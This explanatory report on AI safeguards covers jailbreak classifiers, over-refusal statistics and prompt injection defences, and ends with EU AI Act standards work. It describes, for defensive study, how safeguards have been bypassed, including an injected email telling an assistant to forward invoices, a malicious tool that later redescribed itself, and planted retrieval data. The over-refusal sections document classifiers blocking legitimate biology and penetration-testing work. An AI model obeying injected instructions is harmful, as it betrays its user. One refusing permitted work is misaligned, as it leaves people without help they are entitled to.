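| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
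| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is the clearest improvement. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design uses roughly 1 per cent of the computation needed to run a large model, compared with 23.7 per cent in 2025. It also reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent for the 2025 system as first published to 0.05 per cent. Compared with the first row of the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

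The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests because high-risk jailbreaks were so rare. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The final design is probably more secure, but one discovery is too few to estimate by how much. The attackers, questions and guarded models also changed between some of the tests.

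Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,736 hours. Participants also found none for the design in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

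### How long expert attackers need

The institute's testers have so far found a way past the safeguards of every leading model they have tried, so they report how long it took. In late 2025, Davies said it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. Some developers had raised the time from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times report from May, reports that the same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

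The gap between five hours and ten minutes suggests that providers have concentrated their defences on the few subjects they consider most dangerous. That is sensible, but it makes a provider's best result a poor guide to how its model behaves on other subjects.

These times depend on the testers' skill and access. For its tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some safeguards removed, and the internal reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer. However, once someone publishes a jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes, which is why Anthropic's severity scale includes a score for how easy a jailbreak is to obtain.

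### The arithmetic of layers

OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse, and Anthropic takes a similar approach. Sharma and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the one before it. A second layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first.

Suppose that two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks and that either can block a message. If their mistakes are independent, an attack gets past both with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through. In between, for two filters with the same miss rate p, the share that gets through is

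p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their mistakes. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the result is 5.5 per cent, which is much closer to the worst case than to the 1 per cent a provider might have hoped for.

Two classifiers trained on the same data are likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is probably because the probe uses the main model's internal activity, while the classifiers read only the text.

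When a first filter that uses little compute sends only suspicious messages to a second, and only the second can block them, an attack succeeds by fooling either one. If each filter independently missed 10 per cent of attacks, 19 per cent would get through, compared with 10 per cent for a single filter. The first filter therefore needs a low threshold for flagging messages. In Anthropic's final design, the probe that serves as the first filter forwards about 110 exchanges for every one the system blocks.

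All these percentages apply to a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who can see which messages fail will look for ones that pass both filters, so even if the true figure is 1 per cent, it may soon rise.

### Monitored access and account bans

A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for users who attempt jailbreaks, as well as for individual attacks. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, which leave a record. In the 2025 demonstration, the 339 attackers held more than 300,000 chats, an average of nearly 900 each. Anthropic noted that in a real product it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. A provider can then close or restrict their accounts. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts that it assesses as higher risk, and has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for those users.

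Bans work best against people who need many attempts and have only one account. They do little against someone who copies a finished jailbreak and succeeds the first time, and a banned user can often open another account unless the provider checks identities. Monitoring also reduces privacy for everyone else. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

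Providers can also give trusted users access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the previous version. This arrangement lets the provider keep the public filters strict without shutting out every legitimate specialist, though vetting takes time and a vetted organisation can still have a dishonest employee.

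### Bug bounties and rapid patching

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses instead of using or publishing them. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who beat its 2025 demonstration. Its earlier programme exposed the software fault that let extra text through, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. But a bounty attracts attacks only on the questions it pays for, and the company and the attacker may disagree about what counts as a success. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

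Another report about the same model had larger consequences. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model on 12 June, three days after its release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

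Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but others can check the claim by giving those models the same task. Officials from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

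The episode shows that a provider can fix a specific vulnerability within about three weeks, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle a different one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The model's system card, quoted by SC Media, describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

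### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Even an accurate classifier produces a lot of it, because attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, 100 of them real attempts to get help with a weapon, and its classifier catches 95 of those. If the classifier also blocks 0.05 per cent of the harmless requests, it blocks about 5,000 of them, or 53 for each attack it stops. At 0.38 per cent, it blocks about 38,000, or 400 for each attack.

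Whether this is justified depends on the subject. Few people have an innocent need for detailed instructions on nerve agents, and stopping one attack could save many lives, so 53 mistaken refusals seem acceptable. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic designed its classifiers for Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and find the weak points. Blocking this work can leave the company's systems less secure.

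Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these its "safety margin". With a wider margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless material. The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. When they are triggered, a less capable model answers instead, so the user usually still gets a reply, but of somewhat lower quality.

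The margin was evidently too wide for biologists. thezvi described the range of biological questions that sent users to the weaker model as "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the original blocks had added little safety, although the company could only learn this after frustrating many users.

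### Open weights

Most of these measures no longer apply when a provider publishes a model's parameters, or weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers or monitoring. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but further fine-tuning can remove it. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The provider therefore has to build its safeguards into the model before release.

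Developers can use tamper-resistant training to try to make a model's safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. The developer simulates attacks by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original so that this fine-tuning has less effect. The method resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacks change the model's parameters instead of its input. It has a similar weakness, because the developer can simulate only some attacks and a limited amount of fine-tuning, while an attacker who has the weights can try different methods for as long as they can pay for the computation.

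The other way is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbroken model has less to reveal. But an attacker can supply the missing material through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and a capable model may work some of it out from related knowledge. Removal also affects everyone who uses the model, including vetted defenders, unless the provider keeps a separate, unpublished version for them.

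The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes the model as the company's most capable open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write code that exploits software flaws, and deliberately reduced it. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when it announced this, so nobody outside the company could check its figures. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart had found that the previous model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, but that finding can't show how much removing the data reduced the new model's hacking ability.

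The way Moonshot built the model probably limits the effect of removing data. According to Maier, the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing data at that stage would leave whatever the base had already learned about software and its flaws. General programming skill also helps with hacking, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill from a model it was promoting for programming.

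## Prompt injection: an attacker's instructions in what a model reads

A jailbreaker talks to a model directly, but prompt injection can also come from someone who never uses the system and only writes something it will later read. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, an attacker gives an AI system crafted input containing instructions, "in order to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use". In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page.

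Many attacks are both direct injections and jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its provider forbids, while direct injection diverts a particular system from its purpose. The refund thief used direct injection, since no provider forbids refunds but the furniture shop never meant its chatbot to send them to strangers.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that in indirect injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Banning accounts works against some jailbreakers but is little use here, because the account belongs to the person under attack. An injected instruction can make an assistant give false summaries, recommend fraudulent products or leak private files. It can also make an email assistant send the same malicious message to everyone in the user's contacts, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

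### Why models confuse instructions with data

In a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains the cause of prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that builds database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types may let the visitor add commands of their own. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

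No software enforces a boundary between instructions and data in the text a language model reads. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to disregard commands in it, but this training only gives the model a tendency to disregard them.

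Ordinary emails also contain requests. A supplier may ask a shop to confirm a delivery and copy in the warehouse, and whether an assistant should comply depends on what its user wants. The assistant is easier to hijack when the user leaves more of the task unspecified. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks suited to each defence, sorted its banking tasks by how much the user had specified. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the action open, 23.2 per cent when the request was partly specified and 13.9 per cent when it was complete. The groups were small, but the order was generally the same in other settings.

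### False facts and commands in a retrieval store

Many systems use a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches for passages to add to the model's prompt. An attacker could plant a document in the furniture shop's retrieval store containing a false claim that customers can return a sofa after five years, or an instruction for the chatbot to send customers' addresses to an outside website.

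Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, the false statement counts as data poisoning, because the definition of that attack covers data used in retrieval as well as training data. The command counts as indirect prompt injection. The two definitions overlap, since someone who plants a command has also tampered with retrieval data. Vassilev and colleagues instead treat poisoning of a retrieval store as a technique of indirect injection.

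The draft's division is useful because the two documents call for different measures. When the chatbot repeats the false returns policy, it is working as designed, so neither fewer permissions nor training to ignore commands would help. The shop needs to control who can add documents, record where each came from and check important facts against a source it trusts. The model itself may not detect the error. Models can accept false retrieved text even when it contradicts what they learned in training, and Gipiškis and colleagues list this as a risk source. To defend against the planted command, the shop can also limit what the chatbot can do and keep retrieved text from influencing which tools it uses.

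A document that gives a false bank account for a supplier is harder to classify as prompt injection because it contains no command. An assistant that pays invoices will still act on it, so the shop needs to verify the account as well as limit payments.

### What agents changed

The 2024 catalogue covers prompt injection mainly through its entries on malicious external tools and unintended outbound communication. In the second, a system that can fetch information from a network also sends out confidential data or takes unwanted actions, such as ordering goods. The catalogue's separate part on agents is mostly about risks from a system's own behaviour, such as deception, rather than from outsiders who take control of it.

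Agents have made that gap more serious. The software behind an agent prompts a model, carries out the action the model selects and adds the result to the next prompt. Each result is another place where an attacker can put instructions, and each tool increases what those instructions can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same flaw. The targets included Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, and an agent's stored memory. Poisoned memory is particularly troublesome because the agent may read it again in later sessions.

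*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools aimed at agents. The security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of the prompts it observed, according to a SmarterArticles blog post, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Some of the rise may reflect better detection.

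### Limiting what an email assistant can do

Suppose the shop's owner has an assistant that can read all the shop's email and send messages. A stranger sends what looks like a delivery enquiry but contains an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. Later the owner asks the assistant to summarise the day's email. The theft works only if the assistant reads the stranger's text, has access to the invoices and can send them out, so removing any one of these conditions prevents it.

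Gipiškis and colleagues describe least privilege as a list of permitted options, kept as short as the system's purpose allows. If the owner only wants summaries, the assistant does not need permission to send email. Without that permission, it cannot forward the invoices, however persuasive the stranger's message is.

David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the assistant could reply to the stranger while reading the stranger's email but could not open the invoices. The protection is strong but makes the assistant less useful, because a good reply often depends on invoices or earlier correspondence.

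Sandboxing runs a system in an isolated environment with little or no access to the network or other files. Gipiškis and colleagues describe using it to contain harmful outputs during development and testing. It also suits agents that write and run code. It protects an email assistant less, because the assistant needs outside access to be useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send out confidential data in a plausible message. A sandbox may also have flaws, and Gipiškis and colleagues list a system's escape from one as a risk source.

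With human confirmation, the assistant would ask the owner before sending anything. An owner who had asked for a summary would probably refuse to send invoices to an unknown address. But people can approve the wrong thing. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Invariant Labs built a malicious tool that posed as a harmless one. The tool later changed its description to make the agent misuse a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker.

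Approving a tool once is therefore weak protection. Approving each message is better if ordinary software shows the real recipient and full text, not the model's description of them. But this takes time, and someone who approves fifty harmless messages a day may well stop reading them. The shop could require approval only for messages with a new recipient or an attachment, but an attacker could then try to use messages that have neither.

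### Training and detection

Developers also train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and not to treat text from an email or web page as instructions. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. Indirect attacks may be harder to resist because an agent has to pay close attention to the material that contains them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model failed on 0.21 per cent of indirect attacks, about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

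Training agents on more injection attacks does not necessarily make them safer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that it left agents easier to hijack. Thousands of attacks may be repeats of one attack, so developers should check how varied the collection is as well as how large.

Detection uses a separate program to look for injected instructions. The program is often a classifier like those that providers use against jailbreaks. *AutoDojo* tested a detector called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro on tasks from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security tests in areas such as email and banking, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

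Without the detector, a fixed attack succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. With it, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, presumably because the detector also blocked harmless text that the agent needed. Attacks generated to evade the detector still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time overall, and 13.2 per cent in banking. The detector would therefore serve the shop's owner poorly, because the assistant would fail at nearly half its work and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

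David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Logging the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools is more promising, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls can reveal their early attempts. Logging helps less if the attacker can practise on their own copy of the same assistant.

### Keeping commands and data apart

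All the measures that act on the model leave it to decide which text to obey. One alternative that Vassilev and colleagues suggest is to divide the work between models with different permissions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Zurich university ETH published in 2025, develops this idea. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Anna the delivery dates from a supplier's latest email. In a design like CaMeL, this happens in four steps:

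1. One model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the dates, send them to Anna.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the dates.
3. Ordinary software stores the dates as a variable, with a label that records where they came from.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks the recipient and the labelled data against the shop's security policy.

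If the supplier's email also contains an instruction to forward invoices, the plan does not change, because the first model never receives the instruction and the second cannot send email. This protects better than training because it does not depend on either model recognising the attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* explains that the checks are also more fine-grained than a sandbox's, because they apply to each use of a tool and consider where the data came from.

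CaMeL does not ensure that the extracted data is correct. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that corrupted data an agent relied on, without trying to give it commands. They succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL's division between two models reduced this only to 25.0 per cent, because the second model still extracted some wrong values. Adding the security policies reduced it to 23.1 per cent.

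Part of that result comes from a software fault. When the second model extracted a value from a tool's response, the value lost the label marking it as untrusted, so the policies let it through. Developers can fix this, and the policies should then stop more attacks. But a policy that allows the assistant to send Anna dates from a supplier's email will also allow it to send her false ones. The planted bank account in the retrieval store poses the same problem.

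*Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies another weakness. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with simpler rules instead. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites related systems by other researchers, including FIDES, which controls the flow of information, and Progent, which controls an agent's privileges.

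Separation also restricts what the owner can ask for. The assistant can plan how to send dates to Anna before it opens the email, but if the owner asks it to do whatever the supplier wants, it has to read the email before it can plan. *AutoDojo* found such open requests the easiest to hijack.

### Injection rates in 2026

The table gives attack success rates from developers' tests and from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on Anthropic's system cards. The figures for Opus 5 in a browser come from The Decoder, and the benchmark results come from TechFeed, a Japanese news site.

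| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards; 57.1% with |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03% without safeguards; 2.09% with |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | About 31% without safeguards |
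| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% at one attempt; 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt; 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. The rates also depend on the attacker. The coding test of Opus 4.8 used an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, so its higher rate does not mean that the newer model was weaker.

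Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. Against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent succeeded within 200. With independent attempts, about 86 per cent would have succeeded within ten, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others.

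Even so, progress during 2026 was fast. In the browser, the attack success rate fell from about 31 per cent for Opus 4.8 (before safeguards, according to VentureBeat) to zero for Opus 5 in July. Safeguards may account for some of that difference. A small risk could also remain, because the zero comes from only 129 scenarios. If the true rate were 2 per cent, a test of that size would still produce no successful attacks about 7 per cent of the time.

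The Gray Swan benchmark is a useful check because it tests several developers' models, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It is only partly independent because Anthropic helped develop it, along with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Even a very low success rate can matter when an attacker can repeat an attack on many people at almost no cost. If someone emailed a million people whose assistants each had a 0.21 per cent chance of obeying, about 2,100 assistants would obey. Real attacks may be weaker than OpenAI's, though, and TechRepublic notes that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

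### Whether the problem can be removed

David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully removed in the way that SQL injection, an attack on databases, can be. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

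The case for guarantees by design is that a system can be secure even if its model is easy to fool. Low attack rates in tests cannot give this assurance. Parameterised queries prevented malicious text from reaching the part of the system that runs commands, so databases did not have to recognise it. CaMeL aims to do much the same for an agent's plan.

These positions overlap, since David C also prefers safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions, and cites the work on CaMeL as one of the first major publications on that approach. They still differ on how much a guarantee can cover. If the software is correct, it seems possible to guarantee something narrow, such as that no text in an email can add a recipient. But a guarantee that an assistant will never act on a stranger's false information seems unachievable, because a useful assistant has to rely on some of what it reads.

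David C expects trouble if developers do not design for prompt injection early. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on databases but few had proper defences, and it took a decade of breaches to establish better habits. The shop's owner could start by letting the assistant summarise email and draft replies, and could add a separated design for routine messages. If an email announces a supplier's new bank account, someone at the shop should still telephone the supplier on a number the shop already has.

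## How a list of measures is meant to become a technical standard

Companies can ignore most advice about attacks, but in the European Union such advice can gain legal weight through a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. The law sets a broad duty, such as resisting attacks, and the standard specifies a way to meet it. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. According to the Commission, it brings together experts from industry, society and academia. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue to give committees like this one some text to start from.

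### Text for others to copy

Each entry in the catalogue has a type (risk source or measure), a title and a short description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. The entries are self-contained, so a committee can use one without the others. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote the measures from the viewpoint of a provider's safety team, and they warn that other readers may need to adjust the perspective.

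The paper has a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution, but the catalogue is in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change its entries without attribution. Gipiškis and colleagues also avoided copying significant passages from their sources, so that no third party would hold copyright in the text. This helps standards bodies, which usually sell their standards and need clear rights to every sentence. But a committee can also drop the references to research, and readers of the standard then can't check how strong the evidence for a measure was.

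The descriptions explain what a measure is but not whether or when to use it. Gipiškis and colleagues agree that regulation needs this information too, but they left it out so that others could discuss it separately. People who disagree about requiring adversarial training can still agree on what it is, and the same description can be used under different laws. But a neutral description can make a weak measure look as good as a strong one. The entry on data cleaning, for example, doesn't mention that filters can miss nearly all the poisoned data in a dataset.

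The catalogue also mostly leaves out measures already covered by four ISO/IEC standards on AI management, AI risk and information security. A committee working only from the catalogue could therefore miss many ordinary security controls.

### From data cleaning to a requirement

According to the entry on data cleaning, providers "can" filter a training dataset with several layers of techniques. Suppose a software company fine-tunes a language model to rank job applications, which the AI Act classes as a high-risk use. Someone could plant examples in the training data so that the model favours applicants who use a certain phrase. A committee wants to turn the entry into a requirement that would make this attack harder.

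The committee first has to connect the measure to a legal duty. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which sets out what the standards for high-risk systems must contain, requires each standard to include an annex that links its clauses to the articles of the Act. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex has to note the difference, and the Act's definition prevails.

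The committee then replaces "can" with "shall", which standards use for requirements. "Providers shall filter the training dataset" would still achieve little, because a company could delete some duplicate files once and claim to comply. The table lists the questions the entry leaves open, with invented answers.

| Question | Catalogue entry | What a requirement might add |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | "Providers" | The company that fine-tunes the model, for the data it adds |
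| When? | Not stated | Before each training run, after combining data from all suppliers |
| How much? | Several layers, with no required result | The filter finds at least 90 of 100 planted examples and removes at most 1 per cent of clean data |
| What proof? | Not stated | A record of the test, its results and the person who accepted them |

The catalogue does not always make clear who should carry out a measure, because it uses "provider" both for the developer of a general-purpose model and for a company that builds a product on it. A recruitment software company, for example, can clean its own fine-tuning data, but it has never seen the data on which the developer trained the original model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, deals with part of this problem. Under the amended Act, the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk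 system that uses it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. Even with the responsibilities specified, the commitment evidently needs a lot of explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret it, with a detailed checklist.

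The timing in the table is based on Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. If the company only checked each supplier's data separately, it could miss a problem that appears in the mixture.

The numbers are the hardest part to justify. A filter that really catches 85 per cent of poisoned examples would pass the test of 90 in 100 about one time in ten by luck. A larger test would make this less likely, but the committee would still have to explain why 90 per cent was enough. In its request, the Commission nevertheless asks, where applicable, for test procedures and for "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods" to assess compliance, which a requirement for "adequate data cleaning" alone would be unlikely to satisfy.

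The request does allow standards to be less exact. They may specify a process or a method as well as a technology. A standard that can't deal with every purpose a system might have must at least cover a range of technical options that a manufacturer can assess and use. A catalogue comes close to this, but it lacks guidance on choosing between the options, which the request says the standards should "possibly" include. Without that guidance, a company could choose the cheapest option whether or not it suits the risk.

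Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the text. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it properly reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.

### What counts as the state of the art

Harmonised standards must take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission's request defines this as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", which must be based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and accepted as good practice in the field. It "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage", although in everyday English "state of the art" suggests the newest and best methods. Gipiškis and colleagues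 quote the same definition from an earlier version of the request, and label some of their measures "experimental".

Robustness certificates fit some parts of the definition but not others. The mathematics is well established, and a proof stays valid over time. But the catalogue's label fits because certificates' limits keep them from being generally accepted good practice.

The same goes for tamper-resistant safeguards for open models, because researchers have not settled how long the protection lasts. A related measure in the catalogue makes a model hard to adapt for malicious uses but easy to adapt for other uses. It has a similar problem because a standard would need evidence that attackers couldn't find an easier method.

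In 2024 the catalogue classed using one AI model to evaluate another's outputs as experimental, but developers now do this routinely. Anthropic, for example, used an automatic grader to judge attackers' results in its public test of 2025. The method has probably become good practice for some purposes, although the catalogue also lists mistakes by such evaluators as a risk source. The definition allows for this change with the words "at a given time", but a label in a standard would stay the same until someone revised it.

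A measure without the label may still be immature for some uses. Adversarial training, for example, does not have the label, but it is much better established against small changes to images than for language models. A committee would therefore do better to judge a method for a specific use, such as "adversarial training against small pixel changes", than to classify the whole method as mature or immature.

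The word "necessarily" in the definition means that a standard doesn't have to include experimental methods, but can. The request requires standards to separate the clauses that are necessary for compliance from the rest, so a committee could describe certificates in an optional part. A company could then try them without any suggestion that they were legally required.

Gipiškis and colleagues are stricter about risk sources than about measures. They believe safety engineers should treat knowledge of all the catalogue's risk sources as part of the state of the art, even those with only experimental defences. This seems right, because a provider can act on a danger without a technical fix for it. For example, a developer who knows that others can fine-tune the refusals out of an open model, and that no accepted technique prevents this, can still decide not to publish the weights.

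### Two sets of duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties on attacks depend on the product. Article 15(5) applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components in regulated products. These systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

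It does not name prompt injection or jailbreaking. The general wording clearly covers indirect prompt injection, since a stranger who hides instructions in a job application is an unauthorised third party trying to alter the system's output. It covers jailbreaking less clearly when the attacker is an authorised user of the system. One could argue that the authorisation doesn't extend to attacks, but it would help if a standard settled the point.

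Researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", whereas the Act puts it under cybersecurity. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, listed robustness and cybersecurity separately, and told them to keep those two consistent. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the one meant to support Article 15(5).

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. As Gipiškis and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), though a model can also qualify in other ways. The provider of such a model must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents,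 and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties do not cover the furniture shop's refund chatbot. Article 15(5) does not apply because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. Article 55 may require the developer of the underlying model to test it for large-scale dangers, but not for whether a shop checks its customers' identity. One new rule does apply to the shop. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must now tell users they are dealing with AI. The shop could comply with this rule and still pay a fraudulent refund.

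### Where the Code of Practice puts jailbreaks

A provider of a model with systemic risk can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets Article 55. The Code's safety and security chapter covers jailbreaks and model theft under different commitments.

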